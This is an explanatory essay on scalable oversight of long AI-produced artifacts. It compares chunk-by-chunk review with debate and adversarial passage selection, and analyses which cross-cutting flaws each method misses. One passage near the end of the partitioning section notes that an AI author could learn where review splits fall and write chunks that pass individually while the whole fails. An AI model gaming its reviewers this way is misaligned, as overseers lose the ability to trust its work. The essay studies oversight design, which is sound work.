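# Adversarial selection of passages versus fixed partitioning in the oversight of long artifacts

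## Reviewing work that is too long for one reader

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that deals with supervising AI systems when human time or skill falls short. One of its problems is that an AI system can write a novel, a codebase or a construction plan faster than a person can read it. A person or a weaker AI model must then judge the quality of the finished work, called the artifact, after reading only a small part of it.

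There are two main ways to review work this long. In fixed partitioning, reviewers cut the artifact into chunks before anyone looks for flaws, judge each chunk alone, and pass the results to an aggregator, which is a person, model or rule that combines them into one verdict. In adversarial selection, a party rewarded for showing that the artifact is wrong, usually one of two AI debaters, chooses what the judge reads and may show distant passages side by side.

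Length is a different problem from difficulty. Bowman and colleagues' 2022 definition of scalable oversight concerns systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), who quote that definition in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human overseers long before its difficulty does, and they know of no literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of it.

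The best figures come from software, where companies log every review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026, through 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues check before they join the shared code. Volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers covered about 84% by the end. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but He and colleagues warn that reversals miss many defects. They also regard the company, which put no cap on AI spending, as unusually favourable to AI adoption and not representative of the average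 company.

Other evidence supports this. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in open-source GitHub projects receive no review, and that AI agents do most of the reviewing when there is any. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its AI model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls lines of code an imperfect measure, and expects human review to become the bottleneck if reviewers cannot keep pace. *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) found that monthly book releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and that books containing AI text made up more than half of the 2025 total.

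Pull-request review is already a kind of partitioning. Whoever writes a change decides where it begins and ends, and the reviewer approves it as a unit. The codebase at He and colleagues' company grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines, so a change can easily clash with a file that its reviewer never opens.

### One crane, two sites

Suppose a construction plan has 64 sections. In section 7, the builder's only crane is booked for site A from 12 to 14 May, and in section 52 it is booked for site B on 13 May. Each section is sound on its own, since the dates suit the work and the crane suits the load, but the crane cannot be at both sites on 13 May.

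Whether the bookings clash is a cross-cutting property, meaning that it depends on how separate parts of the artifact relate and cannot be determined from any single part. Sections 7 and 52 are a witness to the flaw, a set of passages that together are enough to show it exists.

Anyone who reads the two sections together can see the clash, so the only difficulty is finding the pair. The plan contains 2,016 pairs of sections, and a judge who spent ten minutes on each would need 336 hours.

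Suppose instead that the reviewers cut the plan into eight chunks of eight consecutive sections. Section 7 falls in the first chunk and section 52 in the seventh. Eight judges report that their chunks are sound, and an aggregator who sees only those verdicts approves the plan. Larger chunks help very little, because a chunk containing both bookings must run at least from section 7 to section 52, which is 46 sections, nearly three quarters of the plan. A split by subject, with all the equipment bookings in one chunk, would have caught the clash, but only because whoever made the split had guessed that the problem was in the equipment bookings.

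### Factored cognition

Factored cognition is the idea of answering a large question through many small questions that different people or models answer separately. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, introduced the term. Its *Factored Cognition* describes a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes to answer a question and may delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each. Each copy can then delegate to 100 copies of its own, and so on. The aim is to work out which questions such a tree of people could answer and which it could not. By July 2018, Ought had published a technical background and built two prototypes, Mosaic and Patchwork, for people to try the idea (Ought, 2018). Factored cognition comes from iterated amplification, a training method that builds a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier subproblems.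 *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the method in full.

Factored cognition does not require splitting a text into fixed chunks. In the scheme Andreas Stuhlmüller described in a spring 2018 talk for Ought, each worker has an isolated workspace with one question, a scratchpad and a budget. The worker can answer, make notes or ask sub-questions, and a different person takes up each sub-question. Workers use pointers to share material that is too large to pass along. For example, a worker who wants to find out why the protagonist of a novel crashed the car sends a reference to the book, which the next person can expand.

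Sub-questions can therefore depend on earlier answers. A worker at the top of the tree might ask which equipment the builder has only one of, learn that it is the crane, and then ask 64 helpers whether their section contains a crane booking and for which days. The helpers each read one section, as they might under fixed partitioning, but their answers still reveal the clash, provided that somebody thinks to ask about equipment.

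### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI models argue about a question while a weaker judge decides who won. The idea came out of an attempt to understand amplification better. Both models state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information, and one model's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in this game, which the paper treats as an open empirical question.

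In one example of AI debate, two agents argue about where a traveller should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They follow this single line of dispute, without listing every consideration about beaches and weather, until neither expects another statement to change the judge's mind. OpenAI's announcement of the idea, *AI safety via debate* (2018), describes this as narrowing a disagreement to simpler and simpler facts until one is simple enough to judge directly.

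Irving and colleagues also considered questions and answers too large to show anyone in full, such as a 100-page report. They proposed letting the agents reveal small parts of the material as they argue, provided the revealed parts are genuine. A debater may say anything about section 52, but a judge who opens it must see the real text. In their experiment, agents uncovered a few pixels of a hidden image under the same rule, and the judge became much more accurate.

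A defender argues that the construction plan is sound, and an opponent argues that it is not. The opponent's best move is to quote sections 7 and 52. Having read the whole plan gives the opponent enough of an advantage to do this without being cleverer than the judge.

Debate is linked to factored cognition partly for historical reasons. The essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* argues for debate without relying on factored cognition.

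### What the contrast between debate and chunks runs together

Comparing a debate over the plan with a chunk-by-chunk review changes three things at once: whether the reading list is fixed or adaptive, whether the passages are chosen by a neutral or hostile party, and whether anyone has a right to reply.

With a fixed reading list, the reviewers decide who reads what before anyone starts reading. Adaptive selection means choosing what to read next based on what one has already read. For example, a reader who learns from section 7 that there is only one crane can look for other crane bookings. A reader can do this without being hostile to the plan. Ought's workers select adaptively, and so does a programmer who searches the codebase for every use of a function before approving a change to it.

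A hostile critic that chooses the passages wins when the judge finds against the artifact. This rewards it for searching thoroughly, but also for finding pairs of passages that merely look bad together. The incentive does not help if the critic cannot see the relevant passages. With a hostile critic in each of the eight chunks, the one holding section 7 could not cite section 52. Adversarial selection also does not require a debate. Irving and colleagues point out that the component that asks sub-questions in amplification could be trained adversarially to expose inconsistencies in the answers it receives.

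The right to reply matters most when the opponent is wrong. Suppose that in section 31 the planners hire a second crane for site B on 13 May. The opponent can still quote sections 7 and 52 exactly, and a judge who sees nothing else would condemn a sound plan. A defender would quote section 31. In later work on debate at OpenAI, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues formalised this exchange in *Writeup*. Each debater lists objections to the other's argument, the other concedes or challenges each one, and a challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. In consultancy, a common baseline for debate, one advisor argues for one answer and nobody replies.

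| Procedure | Reading list | Chooser | Reply | Sections 7 and 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks judged alone | Fixed | Neutral | No | Never meet |
| A hostile critic in every chunk | Fixed | Hostile | No | Never meet |
| Factored cognition | Adaptive | Neutral | No | Meet if a worker asks about the crane |
| Consultancy against the plan | Adaptive | Hostile | No | Meet if the advisor has spotted the clash |
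| Debate | Adaptive | Hostile | Yes | Meet if the opponent has spotted the clash, and the defender may answer |

### The claim under test

The claim is that debate helps with long artifacts because the opponent chooses which passages to examine. An opponent can place sections 7 and 52 side by side, while a reviewer working from a fixed split usually cannot. In an early theoretical case for something close to this, Irving and colleagues argued that debate can work even when no human could think of the question that exposes the inconsistency, particularly when there are too many candidate questions to try. They added that this advantage disappears once amplification has an adversarially trained questioner. If they are right, having a motivated party choose where to look matters more than the two-sided format.

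The crane example makes the claim look stronger than it is, because it assumes the opponent has already found the clash. A real opponent would have to read all 64 sections, notice that the two bookings are for the same crane, and decide that the clash is worth one of its few statements. Under the rules Barnes and colleagues were using, an argument stands when the other side cannot show a flaw in it, so a missed clash would count in the plan's favour.

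It is also unclear how much making the assistant adversarial helps. A neutral assistant with the same access to the plan might have chosen the same two sections. Reviewers might even keep their fixed split and repair it by letting chunks overlap, splitting the plan again in a different way, or having each judge share a list of bookings with the others.

Some flaws are too spread out for any two sections to reveal. If the 64 sections describe work done in sequence, and each stage takes half a day longer than the deadline allows, the project finishes 32 days late. An opponent who quotes two sections can show the judge only one day of that delay.

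## How fixed partitioning reaches a verdict and what it loses

Fixed partitioning has five steps: splitting the artifact into chunks, instructing the readers, judging each chunk, reporting the results, and combining the reports into a verdict. Information can be lost in the process, and better readers recover only some of it.

### From the split to the verdict

Most splits are by length. A rule such as eight sections or 600 tokens per chunk works on any text, and nobody has to know what the text contains. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models read; four make about three English words.) Splitting by chapter or subject takes more thought.

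The instructions determine what the readers look for and what they may report, such as a yes or no, a score, a list of faults or a summary. The aggregator does not see the chunks, so the form of the report limits the information it receives. If the reader of sections 1 to 8 of the construction plan may answer only "sound" or "faulty", the aggregator does not receive the crane booking dates in section 7.

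The readers work separately and can all start at once. The aggregator may then apply a simple rule, such as rejecting the plan if any reader reports a fault. Suppose each reader wrongly faults one sound chunk in 20. Under that rule, a sound plan passes eight readers about 66% of the time (0.95 to the power of eight), and a flawless novel in 200 chunks passes about once in 28,500 attempts. A rule for long artifacts therefore has to tolerate some reported faults, including real ones that only one reader could see. A person or model can weigh the reports more sensibly than a fixed rule, but can judge them only by their wording.

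### Summarising a book in pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI tried the procedure on novels. They trained the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole books, as a test of how people might supervise work that takes too long to check. Graders should read a novel before judging a summary of it, which took them more than 12 hours a book, and writing a summary took at least another hour. One small piece of the divided job took less than a fiftieth of that time.

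GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens, while the training books averaged more than 100,000 words. A program therefore cut each book into about 200 chunks of around 600 tokens, at paragraph breaks where possible. GPT-3 summarised each chunk in at most 128 tokens, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary covered the book, usually after three rounds of merging. The program also supplied as many summaries of the preceding passages as would fit, so that a chunk from the middle of the book had some context. People wrote sample summaries and compared pairs of the model's own, and those comparisons became the training signal.

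The graders judged each summary only against the text the model had received. In the upper rounds that text was other summaries, so a grader could not notice a mistake carried over from a lower round.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020. They gave just over 5% of the best model's summaries six points out of seven and more than 15% five points, but on average the model did much worse than human writers. The whole-book summaries also scored well below the summaries at any single step, because errors from every level ended up in the final summary. Changing only the random seed that set the cuts changed the summaries significantly.

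Splitting the text caused some errors. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this means a dance, but the model saw only its own chunk and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues expected similar trouble with mystery novels, where an early detail turns out to matter only later, and with feelings such as love or resentment that build up through details too minor for any chapter summary. They thought a model that learned where to split might avoid some of these errors, though perhaps not those involving feelings that build up slowly.

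In return, the method gave graders something they could use quickly. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) adds that readers can trace events in the summary back to their place in the book, and that the method works on books of any length.

Models no longer need to have most novels split into chunks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens, nearly 500 times GPT-3's. A 100,000-word novel fills less than a fifth of it. In *CourtPressGER* (2025), a study of press releases about German court rulings, models with large windows such as GPT-4o took in each ruling whole, and only models with smaller windows needed chunks.

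*BookAsSumQA* (2025) describes two methods still commonly used to summarise texts that do not fit in a model's context window. Hierarchical merging is close to OpenAI's procedure. In incremental updating, the model reads the chunks in order and revises a single running summary. Neither a large window nor a better summary lets a human judge read the novel, so people who grade long work still depend on some way of dividing it.

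### Three kinds of loss

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, split the loss from partitioning into three parts. They start from a score, such as accuracy, and compare what the whole system scores with what the correct answer would score. The ratio is the system's fidelity, and it is the product of three others:

- **Task fidelity** is the score of the best possible aggregator working from the best possible reports, divided by the score of the correct answer. "Best possible" means the best that the split and the report format allow.
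- **Aggregator fidelity** is the score of the actual aggregator working from the best possible reports, divided by the score of the best possible aggregator on the same reports.
- **Model fidelity** is the score of the actual aggregator working from the readers' actual reports, divided by its score on the best possible reports.

Multiplied together, the intermediate scores cancel. Xu and colleagues then define each loss as the negative logarithm of its ratio, which turns the product into a sum:

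L(system) = L(task) + L(aggregator) + L(model)

If the three fidelities were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.75, the system would keep 54% of the ideal score. The losses would be about 0.11, 0.22 and 0.29, or 0.62 in total.

Perfect readers eliminate model loss, and a perfect aggregator eliminates aggregator loss. Task loss remains, because its definition assumes that the readers and the aggregator perform as well as the split and the report format permit.

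The crane example shows why more skilled readers would not help. Suppose a corrected copy of the faulty plan books the crane for 20 May in section 52. Eight perfect readers who may report only "sound" or "faulty" would all report "sound" for both plans. An aggregator that relies only on those reports must give both plans the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a general form of this argument using the data processing inequality from information theory. If Y is the correct answer, C is the full text and M is the messages the readers compute from C, then M cannot contain more information about Y than C does. An ideal reader of the whole text therefore does at least as well as any aggregator that works from the messages. *PACE* (2026) points out that this bound holds in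 practice only if both arrangements spend the same number of tokens on reasoning and the single reader does not get worse as the text gets longer.

Real models often do get worse as texts get longer, which is why partitioning can help. In Xu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini looked up a stored value perfectly in texts of up to 16,000 tokens but was right only 60% of the time at 128,000. Xu and colleagues prove that if a single reader's loss grows faster than linearly with length, while each extra chunk adds at most a fixed amount, partitioning does better beyond some length, even with weaker readers. The proof assumes that the task loss is manageable, which is not the case in the crane example.

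### One pair in nine

Xu and colleagues' definitions don't quantify the task loss in the construction plan, but counting pairs of sections gives a rough idea. The plan's 64 sections form 2,016 pairs. Each reader sees eight sections, which form 28 pairs, so the eight readers cover 224 pairs in total. If a clash is equally likely to involve any two sections, the chance that one reader sees both is one in nine.

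Larger chunks slowly raise the share of section pairs that fall within one reader's chunk. Four readers with 16 sections each together cover 24% of the pairs, and two readers with half the plan each cover 49%. A flaw that takes three sections to show, such as three bookings for two cranes, is much less likely to fall within one reader's chunk. Eight readers with eight sections each cover 448 of the 41,664 possible triples, or one in 93.

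Related sections tend to be near each other, and the average hides a large difference between nearby and distant pairs. Of the 63 pairs of neighbouring sections, 56 share a reader. Sections eight or more apart never share one, and the crane bookings are 45 sections apart. A programmer who approves each function separately can likewise miss clashes between functions.

These figures assume a single split and reports that contain no notes about the bookings. They also assume that a reader who sees both bookings will connect them, which may not happen.

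### Six tasks at 128,000 tokens

Xu and colleagues tested partitioning on six tasks, each with 128,000 tokens of text split into chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The tasks were to look up the value stored under a key, find, for example, the second-smallest number in a long list, answer questions in free form, answer multiple-choice questions, summarise a text, and name a character whose name the researchers had masked in a script.

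The main readers were GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, all from 2024. The aggregator was always the same model as the readers, and Qwen2.5 72B wrote the instructions. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 70B, where 1 is perfect:

| Task | Whole text at once | 1,000-token chunks | Best chunk size | 64,000-token chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key lookup | 0.15 | 0.99 | 1.00 (16,000 and 32,000) | 0.91 |
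| Number finding | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.57 (16,000) | 0.39 |
| Free-form questions | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.63 (16,000) | 0.41 |
| Multiple choice | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.46 (4,000) | 0.31 |
| Summary | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.28 (8,000) | 0.21 |
| Masked character | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.17 (64,000) | 0.17 |

Performance on key lookup hardly depended on chunk size, because a single chunk always holds the whole answer. Xu and colleagues class it as a task where neither kind of loss matters much. That holds for the choice of chunk size, but splitting itself mattered for Llama, which did terribly on the unsplit text. GPT-4o, a stronger model, got every lookup right without splitting.

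Splitting also helped a lot with number finding. GPT-4o mini rose from 0.11 to 0.55, and both GPT-4o mini and Llama did better with chunks than GPT-4o did with the whole list (0.33).

The gains for questions and summaries were less certain. On free-form questions, Llama reading chunks clearly beat Llama reading the whole text at only one of the seven chunk sizes. The "best" column also slightly overstates the benefit of splitting, because the chunk size was chosen after the scores were known. However, Xu and colleagues found that testing each size on five documents was usually enough to choose a good one.

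Splitting hurt performance only on the task of identifying a masked character. The clues to who is speaking are spread across the characters' interactions throughout the script, and no single chunk contains enough of them. Even with the whole script, though, Llama identified fewer than one in five characters, and GPT-4o mini did about the same. The result supports the idea of task loss, but it doesn't show how large the loss would be for a reader who could do the task well.

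Xu and colleagues also tried letting neighbouring chunks share 1,000 tokens. With Llama, this barely changed the results on most tasks, and with 16,000-token chunks it lowered the score on free-form questions from 0.63 to 0.54. It did not help identify the masked character. Overlap of that size helps when a cut falls between two related sentences, but it cannot join clues from opposite ends of a script.

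### What the readers may report

Rewriting the instructions helped more than overlap did. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list, and one chunk contains 3, 5 and 40 while another contains 9, 12 and 30. The correct answer is 5. If each reader sends up its smallest number, the aggregator receives 3 and 9 and returns 9. If each sends up its second-smallest, the aggregator receives 5 and 12 and returns 12. Xu and colleagues' planner, the model that writes the instructions, had each reader send up its two smallest numbers. The aggregator would then receive 3, 5, 9 and 12 and return 5.

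Xu and colleagues count this improvement as a reduction in aggregator loss. By their own definitions, it looks more like a reduction in task loss, since it changes what the readers may report and would help even a perfect aggregator. The difference matters for oversight because it means a fixed split does not determine the task loss by itself.

Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026) take this idea further in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*. Their system splits a text by a fixed rule. For tasks about pairs, the readers only label the entries in their own chunks, and ordinary code then compares the labels across all the chunks without a model reading anything further. On a benchmark of such tasks, the system scored up to 28.6 points higher than an earlier one in which the model wrote its own code for dividing the text.

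If the readers of the construction plan labelled every use of the crane with a site and a date, the same code would find the clash. But in the number task and the pairs task, the designer knows in advance which details the readers need to report. A judge checking whether a plan is sound doesn't know this, because the clash might involve the crane, a permit, a road closure or the drying time of concrete. A report that included every such detail would be nearly as long as the plan.

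### Stronger readers

Better models have weakened the case for splitting the text on some tasks. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *PARSER*, gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro questions whose answers depend on facts from more than one place in the text. At its highest reasoning setting, it answered 82% correctly with 7,000 tokens of text and 79% with 896,000, a difference of four questions in 128. Without reasoning, it fell from 78% to 63%, and on a second set of questions it fell from 91% to 80% even with reasoning. Small models still do much worse on long texts. Qwen3.5-4B with reasoning, for example, fell from 80% to 31% over the same range.

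Li and colleagues' own system, which uses fixed chunks, did much better than that. A separate small model reads each chunk, and a lead model that never sees the text sends all the readers a question and uses their answers to decide what to ask next. To find out which of two films had the director who died first, for example, the lead model must learn who the directors were before it can ask when they died. With Qwen3.5-4B in both roles, the system scored 85% at 896,000 tokens. When Li and colleagues gave one reader the whole text instead of chunks, the score fell to 53%. They say that the usual procedure, which fixes the question before any model reads the text, cannot handle questions like the one about the films.

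*ChunkRank* (2026) compared Claude Haiku 4.5 reading documents whole with the same model reading them in chunks. The scores differed little when the answer lay in one place. When it lay in several, whole reading scored 55.1 and chunked reading scored 34.6. Those documents averaged only 1,300 tokens, and the researchers split them on purpose, so length cannot explain the gap. Part of it may come from the aggregator, which took the first answer any chunk produced.

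*An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on page images of 115 documents averaging 121 pages. The model scored 0.193 when the documents were split into chunks and 0.204 when it received them in a single request, compared with 0.444 on documents under 100 pages. Splitting avoided the blurring caused by too many images in one request, but it also broke up the context that many questions needed. The final step could not recover evidence that no reader had reported.

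Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model when splitting a long text among several readers will beat giving it all to one. In their model, a reader loses some accuracy at every step of a long text, and each handover to a fresh reader loses some too. Splitting helps only when it saves more accuracy than the handovers lose, so it never helps if a reader does not get worse with length. They measured both losses on a ledger-reconciliation task and predicted that splitting would win beyond about ten transactions. It won at 20, 50 and 100, but they did not test the crossing point itself.

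Strong models can still gain a lot from a good split. Anchan and Sen cite a case in which an expert-designed division of labour raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 on a task where automatic methods of dividing the work failed. However, the expert knew what the task required, and a fixed rule about length doesn't take that into account. As readers improve, the model loss shrinks and so does the benefit of short chunks, but the loss from separating sections 7 and 52 stays the same.

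### What full coverage provides

Fixed partitioning guarantees that someone reads each passage. If section 19 specifies a beam too thin for its load, a reader will look at that section even if nobody suspects a fault there. The overseer can also estimate how often readers catch such faults by planting a few and counting how many the readers report. If the planted faults are realistic and readers catch three in four, they will miss about a quarter of the real faults of that kind.

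Methods that read only selected passages give up this guarantee. Xu and colleagues tried two versions of retrieval, which searches a text for passages that match the question and gives the model only those. Llama's score on key lookup rose from 0.15 to about 0.8, since the key is a perfect search term. On free-form questions its score fell from 0.56 to 0.38 with one search method and 0.14 with the other, and on the masked-character task it fell from 0.18 to 0.14 and 0.10. Search works badly when the question gives little hint of where to look, as when a judge asks whether a plan is sound.

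Reading in parallel also saves time. On texts of 896,000 tokens, Li and colleagues' chunk readers took 78 seconds per question, compared with 375 for a single model that reasoned over the whole text and 876 for a system that read the chunks one after another. The comparison favours the chunk readers somewhat, because they had a second processor for the lead model. In a one-pass scheme, the total amount of reading is about the same either way, so an overseer can also save money by using cheaper models for the chunks.

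Under fixed partitioning, nobody with a stake in the verdict chooses what the readers see. Section 31 gets a reader even though an opponent would prefer to leave out the second crane it mentions, and no part of the plan goes unread because a critic is dull or lazy.

The artifact's author may still have some influence. An AI system that learns where the cuts usually fall can write chunks that each pass inspection, and training it on the readers' verdicts would reward it for this whether or not the whole plan works.

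## Overlap, repeated splits and shared notes as repairs

A fixed split misses the crane clash because no reader sees both bookings and the readers' reports leave them out. Designers can address either cause without adding an opponent. Extra splits give readers more combinations of sections, and fuller notes give the aggregator more to compare. Designers can also divide only the search among readers, and let each reader consult everything earlier in the artifact. Overlapping neighbouring chunks takes less work than any of these, but it cannot put two bookings this far apart in the same chunk.

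### Nine splits instead of one

Reviewers can improve on the one-in-nine chance that two sections share a reader by splitting the plan again along different lines. In *New constructions for covering designs*, Gordon, Kuperberg and Patashnik (1995) look for covering designs with as little repetition as possible. A covering design is a collection of equal-sized groups drawn from a set of items, such that every pair of items appears together in at least one group. Designs for triples and larger sets work the same way. Here the items are the 64 sections, and each group is one reading of eight sections.

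Each reading covers 28 of the plan's 2,016 pairs, so covering every pair takes at least 72 readings. A design with exactly 72 readings exists, and it covers each pair once. It consists of nine complete splits of the plan with eight readings each, so it takes nine times as many readings as a single split.

The construction places the sections in a grid of eight rows and eight columns. The rows are the original chunks, and the columns form a second split, with sections 1, 9, 17 and so on in the first column. Section 7 is in row 1 and column 7, while section 52 is in row 7 and column 4, so neither split brings them together. The other seven splits follow slanted lines that wrap around the edges of the grid. Ordinary diagonals don't work, because a line that moves two columns per row is back in its starting column after four rows. Some pairs then share several lines and others share none, and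 ordinary diagonals never join sections 7 and 52. Gordon and colleagues instead use a finite geometry, which replaces ordinary arithmetic with a special arithmetic on eight symbols. Any two cells then lie on exactly one line, so exactly one of the 72 readings contains both crane bookings.

Reviewers can avoid the geometry by repeatedly shuffling the sections and splitting them at random. Each shuffle gives sections 7 and 52 the same one-in-nine chance of going to the same reader, so the chance that they still haven't shared a reader after n shuffles is (8/9)^n. That chance is 35% after nine shuffles and first drops below 5% after 26, which take 208 readings. Even then, an average of about 94 of the 2,016 pairs will never have shared a reader.

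Reviewers can also make each reading longer, keeping the original eight chunks but assigning them two at a time so that every pair of chunks goes to one reader. That takes 28 readings of 16 sections each, which covers the plan seven times instead of nine. *Covering Designs*, an online database, lists the best known designs for up to 99 items and groups of up to 25.

All of this works because the crane clash takes only two sections to show. A clash between three bookings for two cranes takes three sections, and the cost of covering every triple is far higher. Schönheim (1964), in *On coverings*, gave a lower bound that anyone can work out by hand:

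1. Take any two sections. Each of the other 62 must join them in some reading, and a reading has six spare places, so the two must appear together in at least 11 readings (62/6 is 10.3, rounded up).
2. Take any one section. It forms 63 pairs with the others, and each pair needs 11 readings. A reading that contains the section contains seven of those pairs, so the section must appear in at least 63 × 11 / 7 = 99 readings.
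3. All 64 sections need 99 appearances each, and a reading provides eight, so the design needs at least 64 × 99 / 8 = 792 readings.

| Sections needed to show the flaw | Readings of eight sections | Times through the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72 | 9 |
| 3 | At least 792 | At least 99 |
| 4 | At least 9,720 | At least 1,215 |

A design with exactly 792 readings is unlikely. A bound by Erdős and Spencer, which Gordon and colleagues quote, guarantees that the smallest design for triples needs fewer than 3,740 readings. The number falls sharply if readers can take in more at once. With 16 sections per reading, the same finite geometries give a design that covers every triple in exactly 84 readings, which amounts to reading the plan 21 times.

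Doubling the length of the artifact roughly quadruples the work. If the plan grows to 128 sections, Schönheim's bound for pairs rises from 72 readings to 304.

More readings also produce more false alarms. If readers still wrongly fault one sound chunk in 20, a sound plan gets an average of 3.6 false alarms over 72 readings and has only a 2.5% chance of getting none. An aggregator can handle this if every reader who reports a clash must quote the sections involved, since checking a quoted pair takes minutes.

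A reader who sees two sections together may still not connect them. In the reading that joins sections 7 and 52, the other six sections come from all over the plan, without the surrounding text that makes each one easy to follow. The same lack of context caused the misread proposal in *Pride and Prejudice*. The original split into consecutive chunks is still the best of the nine for finding local faults.

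### What notes can carry

Notes that list every crane booking would expose the crane clash. How long notes must be, in general, for the aggregator to detect a clash is known precisely from communication complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how many bits two parties must exchange to answer a question.

Suppose two readers each have half of a plan that books equipment by the day. With 50 pieces of equipment and 200 working days, there are N = 10,000 possible bookings. Each half can be written as a string of 10,000 yes-or-no answers, one for each possible booking, and the plan has a clash if both strings have a yes for the same booking. Checking for a clash is therefore the set disjointness problem, which asks whether two sets have any item in common.

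Suppose one reader sends a single note and the other decides. There are 2 to the power of 10,000 possible strings, so if the note has fewer than 10,000 bits, two different strings must produce the same note. Some entry, say the crane on 13 May, is a yes in one of those strings and a no in the other. If the second half of the plan contains only that booking, it clashes with one string and fits the other. The second reader receives the same note either way and so gives the same verdict, which must be wrong in one case.

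That argument covers only the case of one note and perfect accuracy. Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger proved in 1992 that the communication needed still grows in proportion to N when the readers may talk back and forth, make random choices and sometimes be wrong. Razborov found a simpler proof the same year. Roughgarden (2015), in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, recommends this result as the one to remember from the field. Adding a separate aggregator doesn't avoid the bound, because one of the readers could do the aggregator's job.

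Naming a clash takes far less communication than detecting it. A third party who has seen both halves can announce "the crane, 13 May", and each reader then checks one booking. Singling out one entry in 10,000 this way takes 14 bits, or about log N in general. Proving that a plan has no clashes takes far more. Roughgarden shows that even a third party who has seen everything needs about N bits to prove that two sets have nothing in common. An opponent in a debate can therefore prove a flaw in a few words, while a defender has no equally short proof that there are none. These counts exclude the work of finding the clash, since they assume that the third party has already read both halves.

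### When notes are enough

The bound is less of a problem for an ordinary construction plan. In the hard cases in Razborov's proof, each half contains a quarter of all possible entries, or 2,500 bookings in this example. If each of the 64 sections makes ten bookings, the plan has only 640, and a full list at 14 bits each takes about 9,000 bits. Written out, that is perhaps 3,000 words, which one person can sort by date in an afternoon.

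When each reader holds only k items, the number of bits they must exchange depends on k and barely on N. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) explains a method by Håstad and Wigderson that needs only about k bits. Both readers start with the same long list of random subsets of the possible bookings. One reader names the first subset on the list that contains all of that reader's bookings, which takes about k bits. The other reader can then discard every booking outside that subset, since it can't clash, and this usually removes about half of them. The readers swap roles and repeat. If there is no clash, the bookings soon run out, and if there is one, the shared booking is never discarded. The method relies on messages going back and forth. According to *On the communication complexity of sparse set disjointness and exists-equal problems* (2013), about k log k bits are needed when only one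 message is allowed, as when readers report once to an aggregator.

Notes can be shorter still if the readers know the question before they write. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) gave one AI agent a manual of 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries and another agent the error code to look up. When the agent with the manual had to write its message without knowing the code, it could not fit the whole manual into 64 tokens, and the agents answered 74 of 100 cases correctly. When it knew the code first, they answered all 100 correctly. A more compact encoding, which fit the whole manual into 64 tokens, eliminated this difference. But compression can require more reasoning from the reader. With 1,024 entries, the full manual fit into 256 tokens, but the model reading it got only 22 of 25 cases right until Chu and Shen gave it eight times as much room to reason.

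Knowing the question in advance also helps in theory. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) prove in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* that agents who each hold one chunk can look up a value with a fixed amount of communication, however many agents there are, if all of them know what to look for. When the answer depends on a chain of facts, such as the friend of someone's boss, the communication grows with the length of the chain, because each answer determines the next question. A scheme that includes such follow-up questions is no longer a fixed one-pass scheme. It selects adaptively, as recursive language models do when they write code to decide what to read next.

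An overseer who asks only whether a plan is sound can't give readers such a question, or the shared list of N possible entries that the mathematics of disjointness assumes. Readers who look for equipment bookings will not write down that section 15 routes all deliveries through the north gate, or that section 44 closes that gate for repairs.

Evidence from fiction suggests that notes work best for the kinds of information their headings cover. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) had AI models write stories of up to 100,000 words, chapter by chapter. In one setup, the model kept a free-text summary that it rewrote after every chapter. In the other, it kept a structured record with entries for each character's situation, past events and narrative promises not yet fulfilled. An AI judge counted contradictions per 10,000 words. At 100,000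 words, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made 11.8 with the summary and 7.2 with the record, while the figures for GPT-5.6 Luna were 9.4 and 7.2. At 10,000 words, Luna did about equally well with either.

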